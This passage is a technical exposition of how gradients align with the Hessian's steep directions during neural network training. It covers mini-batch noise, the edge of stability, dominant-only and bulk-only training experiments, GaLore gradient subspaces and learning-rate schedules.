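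In the two stable networks, this span almost coincided with the top nine directions of the gradient covariance throughout training, and therefore with the top nine directions of the Hessian. In the three-layer network, its overlap with the Hessian's top nine directions was only about 0.6.

The description is close to Papyan's attribution of the outliers to class averages, which uses gradients for wrong labels. For one example, the gradient with label c′ is Jᵀ(p − e_c′), where e_c′ has a 1 in position c′ and zeros elsewhere. Averaging over all labels, weighted by their probabilities, gives Jᵀ(p − p) = 0, so the weighted wrong-label gradients add up to minus the weighted gradient for the true label. Papyan's k class directions therefore span the same subspace as ordinary class gradients in which each example is weighted in proportion to the probability of its true class. Liao and Kyrillidis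 prove that dropping this weighting barely changes the span if the scatter within classes is small enough. Subtracting g then removes one surplus direction. Little is lost, because they found that g was much shorter than the individual class gradients, which nearly cancel one another. They do not yet have a complete theoretical explanation for why the span should match the Hessian's steepest directions.

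We can bound how fast the span turns under full-batch gradient descent with extremely small steps, where the weights move with velocity −g. Each class gradient g_c then changes at the rate −H_c g, where H_c is the Hessian of the loss on class c alone, and the overall gradient changes at the rate −Hg. Only the parts of these changes outside the span turn it. If P now denotes the projection onto the span, I − P picks out those parts.

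The effect of a change also depends on the vectors g_c − g themselves. Short vectors, or vectors that nearly line up, are easy to tilt. Let D be the matrix whose rows are k − 1 of these vectors. Its smallest singular value σ is the shortest length that D can give to a combination of its rows with coefficients of total squared size one. Putting this together gives

‖dP/dt‖² ≤ (4/σ²) [(k − 1)‖(I − P)Hg‖² + Σ_c ‖(I − P)H_c g‖²]

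where the sum runs over the k − 1 classes in D.

The gap limits how much (I − P)H can stretch a vector. If no class Hessian has negative eigenvalues, the sharpness is S and the curvature outside the span is at most ε, then (I − P)H can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 2√(εS). With S = 100 and ε = 1 this is 20, a fifth of the sharpness. With ten equal classes, the limit for the class Hessians is ten times as large, and negative curvature loosens both limits. Because these limits are loose, Liao and Kyrillidis also measured the terms of the rotation bound directly in the two stable networks, and found them much smaller than σ.

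Dividing the rotation speed by the speed of the weights, ‖g‖, gives a bound on rotation per unit of distance the weights travel, which the instability measures. So the explanation does not require the weights to slow down. But it takes the gap as given and leaves out mini-batch noise, although the experiments used SGD.

An earlier theorem, from *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights* (Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues, 2024), does require the weights to slow down. It assumes that the gradient shrinks as a power of the number of steps t and that the eigenvalue gap never falls below a fixed size. Each step changes the Hessian by at most a constant times the length of the gradient, and the Davis–Kahan theorem turns this into a limit on how far the dominant subspace rotates in that step. If the gradient shrinks faster than 1/t, the rotations add up to a finite total and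 the subspace converges. This is sound, but it mostly shows that the subspace stops moving when the weights do. The theorem also doesn't cover the two-cluster model, where the steep directions never turn, because the gradient there shrinks only as 1/t and the gap goes to zero.

### Gradient subspaces in language models

Much of the evidence from language models concerns a different kind of subspace. In a typical layer, the weights and their gradient G are both m × n matrices. The singular value decomposition of G is a sum of rank-one matrices sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, ordered from the largest sᵢ to the smallest. The first r vectors uᵢ span the layer's gradient subspace. This definition uses no second derivatives, so the subspace need not be related to the steep directions of the Hessian.

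Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, used these subspaces to save memory. Adam normally stores two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. GaLore stores them for a smaller matrix instead:

1. Compute u₁, …, u_r from the current gradient and put them in the columns of a matrix U.
2. At each step, replace the gradient G with the r × n matrix UᵀG and let Adam calculate an update of that size.
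3. Multiply the update by U to return it to the full m × n shape, and change the weights.
4. After T steps, usually 200, recompute U.

In a model with about a billion weights, GaLore used r = 512 where the full width was 2,048. It reached a perplexity of 15.64, compared with 15.56 for ordinary training. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) The estimated memory for weights and running averages fell from 7.80 to 4.38 gigabytes. For a model with seven billion weights, the perplexity was 14.65 with GaLore and 14.61 with ordinary training.

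These updates are low-dimensional only compared with the full layer. For a square matrix of width 2,048, updates with r = 512 can still use about a million dimensions, a quarter of the total, and which quarter they use changes during training. LoRA, a method that keeps the total change to each matrix at a low rank, did worse with the same r, reaching a perplexity of 19.21. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because the best weights are not a low-rank change from the starting point, or because LoRA alters the dynamics of training.

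They recomputed U only occasionally because, they argued, the gradient's low-rank structure changes slowly. Values of T between 50 and 1,000 worked about equally well, while switching too often or too rarely slowed progress. Jaiswal and colleagues compared gradient subspaces between checkpoints of a 130-million-weight language model. The subspaces settled quickly for the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and for the gate matrices in the feed-forward blocks. They settled slowly or not at all for the value matrices, which carry the information that passes between tokens, and for the feed-forward blocks' up and down matrices. Subspaces in early and late layers settled sooner than those in middle layers. The matrices with settled subspaces also tended to end up with low-rank weights.

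*GaLore 2* (2025) still listed the mechanics of subspace updates among the method's open questions. *No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) then tested whether there was a slowly changing subspace at all. In a billion-weight model, each recomputed subspace was nearly perpendicular to the previous one, with an average cosine below 0.07 between matching directions. Fast rotation could explain this, so Thomas added a control with no training between the two measurements. Using a trained model with 160 million weights and r = 128, Thomas split one batch in half and computed a subspace from each half. The average cosine between these two subspaces was 0.47, almost as low as the 0.45 between successive subspaces during training. Only about 39 of the 128 directions could be recovered from both halves.

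Most of the apparent rotation was therefore sampling noise. The cause is again the lack of a gap, this time between singular values. Around the 128th, each is only about 0.5% larger than the next, and averaging over more data did not produce a gap. The two halves agreed somewhat better at earlier points in training, with average cosines between 0.50 and 0.59, so a modest amount of the rotation may have been real.

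Thomas found the same weak agreement in language models with 70 million to 8 billion weights. GaLore can still work because its subspace captured about 70% of the gradient's squared length after every refresh, and many choices of the less important directions would capture a similar share. GaLore's tolerance for different values of T is therefore poor evidence that the subspace changes slowly. The control also makes the layer comparison by Jaiswal and colleagues harder to interpret, because low similarity between checkpoints can mean either that a subspace moved or that one batch was too little data to determine it.

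These findings don't contradict the 2018 result of Gur-Ari and colleagues, who studied about ten directions of a Hessian computed from all the training data. Thomas also found a small set of reproducible directions, and GaLore uses many more than that set contains.

### How long a fixed quadratic can replace the loss

Meterez and colleagues tested how stable the curvature as a whole is during training. They saved their 150-million-weight language model after every tenth of its training. From each checkpoint, they trained for another tenth of the original budget on a simplified loss with fixed curvature, then evaluated the resulting weights on the true loss.

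They used two simplified models. The linearised model treats the network's output scores as linear functions of the weights, with slopes fixed at the checkpoint, but keeps the cross-entropy loss. The quadratic model also replaces the cross-entropy with a quadratic whose curvature is the Gauss–Newton matrix JᵀAJ at the checkpoint. They chose this matrix over the full Hessian because it has no negative eigenvalues, so the quadratic cannot fall without limit. The table gives the percentage of the whole training budget for which each model predicted the fall in loss to within 10%. The maximum possible value is 10.

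| Batch size | Simplified loss | From 10% | From 30% | From 50% | From 70% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearised | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linearised | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearised | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

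The quadratic is almost useless early in training and very good near the end. It holds the matrix A fixed, while the linearised model lets A change with the predicted probabilities. The linearised model usually stays accurate for longer, which suggests that changes in those probabilities cause some of the quadratic's failure. Smaller steps might explain some of the late success, since the learning rate in these runs fell to a tenth of its peak. But Meterez and colleagues describe the same contrast between early and late training in runs with a constant learning rate.

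A good prediction of the loss does not show that each steep direction stayed fixed, because some could turn with little effect on the loss. Steady eigenvalues do not show that the curvature is fixed either. The eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix changed little between the middle and the end of training, yet the quadratic from the middle checkpoint stayed accurate for at most 1.9% of the budget. Either the eigenvectors turned, or the part of the Hessian that the quadratic leaves out affected its accuracy.

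## Why the gradient points into the steep directions

Steep directions that stay fixed confine training only if the steps point along them. Gur-Ari and colleagues tested whether they do by splitting the gradient into its projections onto the dominant and bulk subspaces. They used the same three classifiers in which they had seen the dominant subspace persist, one trained on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks with plain SGD, with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.1 in the two smaller networks, but for the measurements they computed the gradient over the whole training set.

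In all three networks, the dominant subspace's share of the gradient's squared length started small and rose close to 1 early in training. In the MNIST network, the 20 steepest directions together held 20% of it before training. After 50 steps, the ten steepest held 93% and the next ten held 1%. The gradient was spread over the ten steepest directions rather than aligned with any single eigenvector.

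Gur-Ari and colleagues used squared lengths, while the dominant fraction uses plain lengths. Their 93% therefore corresponds to a dominant fraction of 0.96, and a dominant fraction of 0.95 corresponds to 90% on their scale. Even at a dominant fraction of 0.95, the bulk component is 31% as long as the whole gradient.

### A cheaper measurement

Finding the top eigenvectors at many points in training is expensive, so Gur-Ari and colleagues also used a proxy that needs only one Hessian-vector product. It is the cosine of the angle between g and Hg:

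g·Hg / (‖g‖ ‖Hg‖)

Suppose ten eigenvalues are in the proportions 1, 2, …, 10 and all the others are zero. If the gradient has equally large components along the ten eigenvectors, the cosine is 55/√(10 × 385), or 0.89. If the gradient instead pointed in a random direction in the space of 90,000 weights, the cosine would be about 0.01. The table gives the average cosine over the last 1,000 steps of training in the experiments with real data labels and in one regression task.

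| Data | Network and training | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No hidden layers | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Fully connected, smooth activation function | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Fully connected, learning rate 0.01 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Fully connected, batches of 256 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, with dropout, batch normalisation and an extra layer | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, trained with Adam | 0.89 |
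| Noisy sine curve (regression) | Fully connected, batches of 100 | 0.99 |

The cosine between g and Hg can be high even when the gradient lies outside the steep directions. If g lies along any single eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, Hg is parallel to g and the cosine is 1, however small the eigenvalue. In the three-weight example, once full-batch descent has removed p, the cosine approaches 1 while the dominant fraction approaches 0. But for most of the classifiers in the table, Gur-Ari and colleagues also measured the dominant fraction directly and found it close to 1, so the conclusion does not depend on the cosine.

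### From alignment to learning

For a small change Δ in the weights, the loss changes by approximately

g·Δ + ½Δ·HΔ

The slope term g·Δ uses the gradient at the start of the step, and the curvature term ½Δ·HΔ corrects for how the gradient changes over the step. A full-batch step has Δ = −ηg, so its slope term is −η‖g‖². If 93% of the squared gradient lies in the dominant subspace, keeping only that part of the step preserves 93% of the slope term. Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace, which assumes that the slope term approximates the change in loss well.

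They also suggested a possible reason why such networks train so easily. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the usual guarantees for gradient descent do not apply. But the loss curves upwards in all the dominant directions, so a search confined to them might behave more like a convex problem. They proposed a low-dimensional version of Newton's method, which would divide the gradient's component along each dominant eigenvector by the curvature in that direction.

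Gur-Ari and colleagues considered and rejected a simple argument against the alignment. If the Hessian stays constant, a full-batch step with learning rate η multiplies the gradient's component along an eigenvector with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. When η is small, the steep components shrink fastest, so the gradient should turn towards the bulk. They replied that the bulk directions are flat, so the loss has no slope there for the gradient to turn towards, and that a constant Hessian may be a poor approximation over many steps. The first point is correct for their two-cluster model, in which the bulk is exactly flat. For real networks, it depends on whether the loss has a small slope in the bulk.

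### Switching the noise off

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this by removing the mini-batch noise. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) on 1,000 sentences labelled as positive or negative. With SGD and batches of 50, the dominant fraction of the full-data gradient rose to near 1 in all three networks, as expected from the 2018 measurements.

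They then ran the MNIST network for 20,000 steps of SGD at a learning rate of 0.01 and switched to full-batch descent at the same learning rate. The dominant fraction dropped to near 0 almost at once. When they instead started with full-batch descent and switched to SGD, the fraction jumped from near 0 to near 1. The training loss and the top eigenvalues changed fairly smoothly at both switches, so a sudden change in curvature cannot explain the drop or the jump.

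In runs that used the full batch from the start, the dominant fraction stayed near 0 in all three networks after a few early steps. The gradient therefore lay almost entirely in the bulk, where the loss has little curvature but still slopes. So the argument that Gur-Ari and colleagues rejected predicts the gradient's direction correctly when the learning rate is small and there is no noise.

Song and colleagues also compared the paths the two methods took from the same starting weights. The distance between the paths was much smaller than the distance either had travelled, so two networks with nearly the same weights could have full-data gradients almost at right angles. As in the three-weight example, this happens because a small shift in a steep direction changes the gradient a great deal.

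As expected, more noise made the gradient align more with the steep directions. When Song and colleagues varied the batch size between 50 and all 5,000 images, smaller batches gave a higher dominant fraction, while the loss curves stayed similar. They also added Gaussian noise, equally strong in every direction, to full-batch descent, and alignment again increased with the amount of noise. So the noise does not have to favour the steep directions to make the gradient point along them.

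### An example with two weights

Song and colleagues reproduce the effect with two weights, x and y, and the loss

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

The dominant subspace is the x axis, where the curvature is 1,000, and the bulk is the y axis, where it is 1. L is the average of two losses, L + 100xy and L − 100xy, and SGD imitates mini-batches by picking one of them at random at each step. The learning rate is 0.0001.

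With full-batch descent from (1, 1), each step shrinks x by 10% and y by 0.01%. The gradient starts at (1000, 1), almost entirely in the dominant direction. After 100 steps it is about (0.03, 0.99), so the dominant fraction is 0.03.

SGD replaces the update for x with

x ← 0.9x ± 0.01y

where the sign is random. Now x cannot settle at zero until y does. Suppose that the weights are at (0.01, 0.5). The gradient of L there is (10, 0.5), which has a dominant fraction of 0.999, although the weights are only 0.01 away from the line x = 0.

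A full-batch step from this point would reduce the loss by about 0.0095, nearly all of it by changing x. An SGD step moves x to either 0.014 or 0.004. The part of the loss that depends on x, 500x², then goes from 0.05 to either 0.098 or 0.008, which average 0.053. The step in x therefore raises the loss slightly on average, even though the gradient points almost straight along x.

If we hold y at 0.5, we can find the level at which x settles. Each step multiplies the average of x² by 0.81 and adds 0.005², so this average settles at 0.000025/0.19, or about 0.00013. The typical size of x is the square root of that, about 0.011. At this level, the average change in loss from steps in x has two parts:

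- The slope term is −0.0001 × (1000x)², which averages about −0.013 per step.
- The curvature term is ½ × 1000 × (Δx)², which averages about +0.013 per step.

The slope and curvature terms for x cancel exactly, because when the average of x² is stable, so is the average of 500x². The slope term for y is only −0.000025 per step, more than 500 times smaller than the one for x, but y's curvature term is negligible, so all the remaining progress comes through y. As y shrinks, the noise in x shrinks in proportion, so the dominant fraction typically stays near 0.999.

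A gradient that aligns with the dominant subspace therefore doesn't imply that learning happens there. The slope term can lie almost entirely in that subspace and still predict the change in loss poorly, because the curvature term is concentrated there too. Reducing x helps only once. If we switched off the noise at y = 0.5, the loss would fall by about 0.066 as x went to zero, and after that only changes in y could reduce it further.

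For real networks, Song and colleagues propose that the loss is shaped like a valley, with steep walls in the dominant directions and a floor that slopes gently down through the bulk. Noise keeps the weights slightly up the walls. They offer this as a plausible explanation and have no theory for it beyond the two-weight example. It does account for the switching experiments and for how close the two paths stay. A more direct test is in *What happens to the loss when training can use only one of the two subspaces*.

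The valley may also explain why some optimisers take steps that are less aligned with the steep directions than the gradient is. Momentum adds up past gradients, so components that keep changing sign partly cancel and steady ones accumulate. In the MNIST network, Song and colleagues found that the dominant fraction of the updates was between 0.5 and 0.8 for SGD with momentum, and between 0.05 and 0.5 for Adam. The cosine of 0.89 that Gur-Ari and colleagues reported for Adam is consistent with this, because it describes the gradient, not the step Adam makes from it.

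### How much alignment the noise produces

The calculation for x works in any direction of a quadratic loss. With curvature λ and gradient noise of variance κ², the average squared displacement settles at ηκ²/(2λ − ηλ²). Multiplying by λ² gives the average squared gradient, which is close to ½ηλκ² when the learning rate η is small. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* uses these averages to prove a formula for the dominant share of the squared gradient late in training, in the limit of many dimensions.

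This share depends on how the noise is spread across directions. For example, a Hessian might have ten dominant eigenvalues of 50 and 90,000 bulk eigenvalues of 0.01. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, each direction contributes in proportion to its eigenvalue λ. The dominant directions then contribute 500 and the bulk 900, so the dominant share is 36%. If the variance of the noise is proportional to the curvature, each direction contributes in proportion to λ². The totals become 25,000 and 9, and the dominant share rises above 99.9%. Real mini-batch noise is probably closer to the second case, since Liao and Kyrillidis found that its strongest directions nearly coincide with the Hessian's.

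The theorem applies after every direction has settled and SGD has stopped making progress, even in the bulk. Alignment in real networks appears much earlier. The convolutional network of Song and colleagues had a training accuracy of only about 53% when its dominant fraction passed 0.95. At that stage the loss still slopes in the bulk, and the noise must outweigh this slope for the gradient to align, so the batch size matters. The theorem also assumes that the dominant subspace makes up a fixed share of all the dimensions, whereas in a classifier it has about ten dimensions out of thousands or millions.

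In simulations with 500 dimensions, 50 of them dominant, the alignment first fell and then rose. It fell because the weights start far from the minimum along the steep directions and descend towards it, much as they would without noise. Once they are close to the minimum along those directions, noise determines the steep part of the gradient. The alignment settled closer to 1 when the ratio of the smallest dominant eigenvalue to the largest bulk eigenvalue was larger, across ratios from 5 to 500.

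*A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks trained to satisfy physical equations and questions the usual practice of choosing directions by their curvature. It instead ranks the Hessian's eigenvectors by their share of the squared gradient and keeps the fewest whose combined share reaches a set threshold, so it does not assume that the steepest directions matter most. But under SGD in the two-weight example, this ranking would still select x, because more than 99% of the squared gradient lies along x. A better choice of directions cannot by itself separate lasting slope from the effect of noise.

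### The edge of stability

Large steps can also keep the weights away from the valley floor, even without noise. In a direction with curvature S, a full-batch step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement x from the valley floor by 1 − ηS. With a learning rate of 0.01, this factor is −1 when S is 200. When S is 202, it is −1.02, so x changes sign at every step and its magnitude grows by 2%. After 50 steps, the magnitude is 2.7 times as large. On a quadratic loss, this growth would continue indefinitely.

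In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained an image-classifying transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with full-batch descent at a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness rose during training, as it usually does in neural networks for reasons that theory has not yet explained, and reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and the loss went up. But before training could diverge, the sharpness fell below 200 and the oscillation died down. This cycle then repeated. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell over the long run.

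Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the sharpness falls in time. A displacement x along the steepest direction adds about ½Sx² to the loss. The sharpness S depends on the other weights, so this extra loss has a gradient of ½x²∇S in those weights, where ∇S points in the direction that increases the sharpness fastest. Gradient descent moves against this gradient, which lowers the sharpness. The sign of x flips at every step, but x² stays positive, so the reductions in sharpness accumulate while the steps along the steepest direction nearly cancel.

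Let s be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Near the edge, the two quantities change approximately as follows:

x ← −(1 + ηs)x

s ← s + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary progress on the loss raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. For example, let η = 0.01, α = 10 and β = 2,000. When x is 0.05, the sharpness rises by 0.075 per step. Once the sharpness is above 200, x grows. When x reaches 0.2, the sharpness is falling by 0.3 per step, and once it drops below 200, x starts to shrink. The two effects on the sharpness cancel when x is 0.1. Damian and colleagues note that the equations have the form of a predator–prey model, in which each quantity keeps the other within bounds. Their analysis covers one unstable direction, but in practice several can be unstable at once.

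The oscillation also makes the gradient point into the steep directions. At x = 0.1, the gradient has a component of about 20 along the steepest direction. If the rest of the gradient has length 1 and lies in the bulk, the dominant fraction is 0.999. Yet the oscillation does not bring the weights closer to a solution. Damian and colleagues show that progress continues in the other directions, roughly as if training were minimising the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η.

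Song and colleagues confirmed on the MNIST network that the alignment changes. Full-batch descent at a learning rate of 0.01 had kept the dominant fraction near 0. At 0.1, the limit on the sharpness is 20, and when the sharpness reached that limit, the dominant fraction jumped to nearly 1 and stayed there. Neither run had mini-batch noise, so noise cannot be the cause here.

With SGD and a large learning rate, both causes can operate together, and the edge is harder to locate. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) proves that SGD can become unstable while the ordinary sharpness is still below 2/η. Stability depends instead on the batch sharpness, which is the curvature of a mini-batch's own loss along that mini-batch's gradient. In experiments with a learning rate of 0.01, *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that the batch sharpness clustered near 200 at three batch sizes. The ordinary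 sharpness settled only slightly lower than in full-batch training, at about 200 for batches of 100 compared with 208 for the full batch.

The alignment that Gur-Ari and colleagues originally measured may therefore have had either cause or both, since they mostly used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1. Song and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in the switching experiments by using a learning rate at which the sharpness was still rising steadily, and in those experiments noise alone was enough to produce the alignment.

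## What happens when training is held to the steep directions or kept out of them

If movement within the dominant subspace is mainly what reduces the loss, training should still work when every step has to lie in that subspace. Song and colleagues tested this on the three networks in which they had seen the gradient align with this subspace. The subspace had ten dimensions for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and two for the transformer.

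### Keeping one part of each step

The experiment has four steps:

1. Train with plain SGD at a constant learning rate, using batches of 50. The learning rate was 0.01 for the fully connected network and 0.001 for the other two.
2. Track a moving average of the gradient's dominant fraction.
3. When the average passes 0.95, compute the matrix P that projects onto the dominant subspace. From then on, replace the mini-batch gradient g with Pg in one run and with (I − P)g in another. A third run continues with g.
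4. Recompute P at every step.

Because P changes with the weights, the dominant-only run does not have to stay in one fixed plane.

At a dominant fraction of 0.95, the dominant part of a step keeps 90% of the loss's slope term and the bulk part keeps 10%. If this term determined progress, dominant-only training would be almost as fast as SGD, and bulk-only training would be about a tenth as fast.

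In all three networks, the loss stopped falling when dominant-only training began, and eventually rose slowly. With bulk-only training, it fell about as fast as with ordinary SGD. In the dominant-only runs, the weights moved a short distance from the switching point and then mostly stayed there. In the bulk-only and ordinary SGD runs, they kept moving away at similar speeds.

At the switch, training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, which had only two labels to choose from. Both networks still had plenty to learn, so the stall does not come from the loss already being low.

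The main experiments used mean squared error as the loss. Song and colleagues repeated the dominant-only run with cross-entropy, and with two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-8. The loss stalled each time. They did not report bulk-only runs for these cases, so the evidence that bulk-only training succeeds covers fewer settings than the evidence that dominant-only training fails.

### Why a smaller learning rate would not help

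The previous section's two-weight example accounts for the stall: noise keeps the weights slightly up the steep walls of a valley, and steps along the walls gain nothing on average. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* turns this into a condition on the learning rate. On a quadratic loss, take a direction with curvature λ, displacement c and gradient noise of variance κ². One step in this direction changes the loss on average by

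−ηλ²c² + ½η²λ(λ²c² + κ²)

This is negative only if η is below 2λc²/(λ²c² + κ²). Adding the two terms over all directions in a subspace gives a learning-rate threshold for it. When the dominant eigenvalues are much larger than the bulk ones, the dominant subspace has the lower threshold at almost every level of alignment. At a learning rate between the two thresholds, dominant-only steps then raise the loss while bulk-only steps reduce it.

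In the two-weight example, with y at 0.5 and x at its typical size of 0.011, the threshold learning rate is 0.0001 for x and about 0.32 for y. The threshold for x equals the example's learning rate because x has settled at the size where its steps neither raise nor lower the average loss.

A smaller learning rate would let x settle closer to zero, but this could give only a one-time reduction in the loss of at most 0.066. Song and colleagues saw something similar in real networks without noise. With full-batch descent at a small learning rate, dominant-only training hardly moved the weights. The low-dimensional Newton method that Gur-Ari and colleagues proposed would therefore gain little at this stage. It would reach the valley floor sooner but could make no further progress from there.

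Bulk-only training kept up with SGD in the real networks, but the example does not reproduce this. If bulk-only training starts with x at 0.011 in the example, x never changes, so the loss cannot fall below 0.066. One possible reason for the difference is that the dominant subspace in the real networks turns as the weights move, so later bulk steps can remove a displacement that earlier ones could not reduce.

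The experiment also does not cover the period before the gradient aligns, when the steep directions may matter a great deal. In the two-weight example, the initial fall of x from 1 to near zero reduces the loss from 500.5 to about 0.5.

### Other ways of training

Song and colleagues also tested training at the edge of stability, where oscillation causes the alignment. They trained the MNIST network with full-batch gradient descent for 2,500 steps, then switched to dominant-only or bulk-only training. Dominant-only training stalled again. Bulk-only training reduced the loss as well as the unmodified method, although its sharpness rose past the usual limit. With SGD at large learning rates, where noise and oscillation act together, dominant-only training increased the loss.

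They found the same split with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method designed to find flat solutions. SAM moves a distance ρ uphill along the gradient, measures a new gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. In a direction of curvature λ, the new gradient is larger than the old one by a factor of about 1 + ρλ/‖g‖. Steps therefore become unstable when

ηλ(1 + ρλ/‖g‖) = 2

With a learning rate η = 0.01, a perturbation radius ρ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.1, SAM's limit on the sharpness is about 14, compared with 200 for ordinary gradient descent. SAM's limit falls further as the gradient shrinks. In the MNIST network, SAM's updates aligned with the dominant subspace when the sharpness reached this limit. When the updates were restricted to one subspace from step 5,000, training stalled in the dominant subspace but not in the bulk.

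SGD with momentum and Adam take steps that align less with the dominant subspace, but keeping only the dominant part of those steps also stopped progress. To compare how these methods treat the two subspaces, Song and colleagues defined an effective learning rate for each. If Δ is the step that the optimiser takes and g is the full-data gradient, the effective rates are

dominant: −Δ·Pg / ‖Pg‖²

bulk: −Δ·(I − P)g / ‖(I − P)g‖²

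For plain gradient descent, both equal η. The table gives the averages over the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training.

| Network | Method | Dominant rate | Bulk rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| | With momentum | 0.0012 | 0.1005 |
| | Adam without momentum | 0.3317 | 0.4021 |
| | Adam | 0.0356 | 0.7301 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Gradient descent | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
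| | With momentum | 0.0010 | 0.0101 |
| | Adam without momentum | 0.0191 | 0.0289 |
| | Adam | 0.0046 | 0.0802 |
| Transformer, sentences | Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| | With momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| | Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| | Adam | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

The momentum setting was 0.9, so each step adds the current gradient to 0.9 times the previous total. A steady gradient accumulates to 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten times its size, which is consistent with the bulk rates of about ten times η for the two image networks. A gradient that changes sign at every step accumulates to only about half its size. If it changes sign less often, the accumulated step can still point in the old direction after the gradient has reversed, which lowers the average dominant rate further.

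Methods with a higher bulk rate also trained faster. Song and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why momentum and Adam work so well. The comparison shows only a correlation, because the methods also differ in other ways, including Adam's separate learning rate. A stronger test would change only the size of the bulk steps.

### The valley and learning-rate schedules

The valley picture has also helped to explain an odd pattern in the loss when language models are trained with warmup-stable-decay schedules. The usual schedule lowers the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve, so the run's length must be fixed in advance. Warmup-stable-decay schedules avoid this by holding the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, for as long as desired, then lowering it quickly when someone wants a finished model. The loss stays fairly high during the constant phase and drops sharply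 during the decay, as if most of the learning took place at the end.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, conjecture that the loss of a language model is shaped like a river valley, with a river running gently downhill between steep hillsides. Under this assumption, a large learning rate moves the weights quickly along the river but makes them bounce high up the hillsides. Lowering the learning rate lets them settle near the river, and the loss then reflects the progress they had already made.

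If the gradient noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared displacement in a direction of curvature λ settles near ησ²/(2λ). This displacement raises the loss by ½λ times that amount, or ησ²/4, regardless of the curvature. With d steep directions, the loss is therefore about dησ²/4 higher than on the river. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* proves a bound of this kind. It also proves that, for small learning rates, the distance travelled along the river after t steps is close to the distance noiseless gradient descent covers in time ηt. So 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 go about as far along the river as 10,000 steps at 0.001, but leave the weights ten times as high above it.

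This explains how the loss can drop sharply in the decay phase without that phase doing most of the learning. But it assumes that the loss is shaped like a river valley, and the evidence that this holds for language models is mostly indirect. Dremov et al. (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, plotted the loss around the weights during the decay phase. The plots were consistent with a river valley, but they show only a few of a model's millions of directions. *Through the River* finds that a version of Adam that needs no learning rate schedule follows the river without a decay phase. If that is right, lowering the learning rate is only one way to get close to the valley floor.

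### Making the bulk steps larger

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, multiplied the dominant part of every step by α and the bulk part by γ, so that α = γ = 1 is ordinary training. They trained a two-layer transformer with 2 million weights using SGD for 4,000 steps, then tried values from 0.1 to 3 for each factor.

Changing α, the factor on the steep directions, had little effect on how fast the loss fell overall, but large values caused sudden spikes in the loss. Training was much faster with γ, the factor on the bulk, set to 3. Setting both factors to 3, which is the same as tripling the learning rate, made training diverge. Unlike the table of effective learning rates, these results are causal evidence that the steep directions limit the learning rate and that the bulk could use a larger one.

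They then used α = 0.5 and γ = 4 to speed up SGD with momentum in two image classifiers, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100. In 50 epochs (passes through the training data), both networks matched the test accuracy that the tuned baseline reached in 200.

Finding the dominant subspace by Lanczos iteration would cancel such savings. One estimate for ResNet-18 took 162 seconds, compared with 0.42 seconds for the method Zhou and colleagues used instead, a principal component analysis of recent steps. The idea is that steps along steep directions keep changing sign, so they vary more than steps in the bulk. In the small transformer, the two directions this method found almost coincided with the top two eigenvectors of the Hessian. Their supporting theorem is narrow because it assumes a fixed quadratic on which all k steep directions are practically at or beyond the edge of stability.

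For larger models, they estimated a separate 50-dimensional subspace in each block of weights. They tested this on an image transformer and on language models with 72 million and 134 million weights. On all three, their method needed about half as many steps as AdamW, the standard version of Adam, to reach the same performance. The table shows the resources it used for the smaller language model.

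| Method | Steps | Memory per processor | Time | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 100,000 | 10.2 GB | 10.7 hours | 2.54 |
| AdamW, using memory for larger batches on each processor | 100,000 | 17.6 GB | 9.3 hours | 2.54 |
| BSFA | 50,000 | 18.2 GB | 5.9 hours | 2.49 |

The extra memory stores the estimated directions. Storing them with 4 bits per number cut total memory to 11.5 GB and raised the loss to 2.54, still what AdamW reached after twice as many steps.

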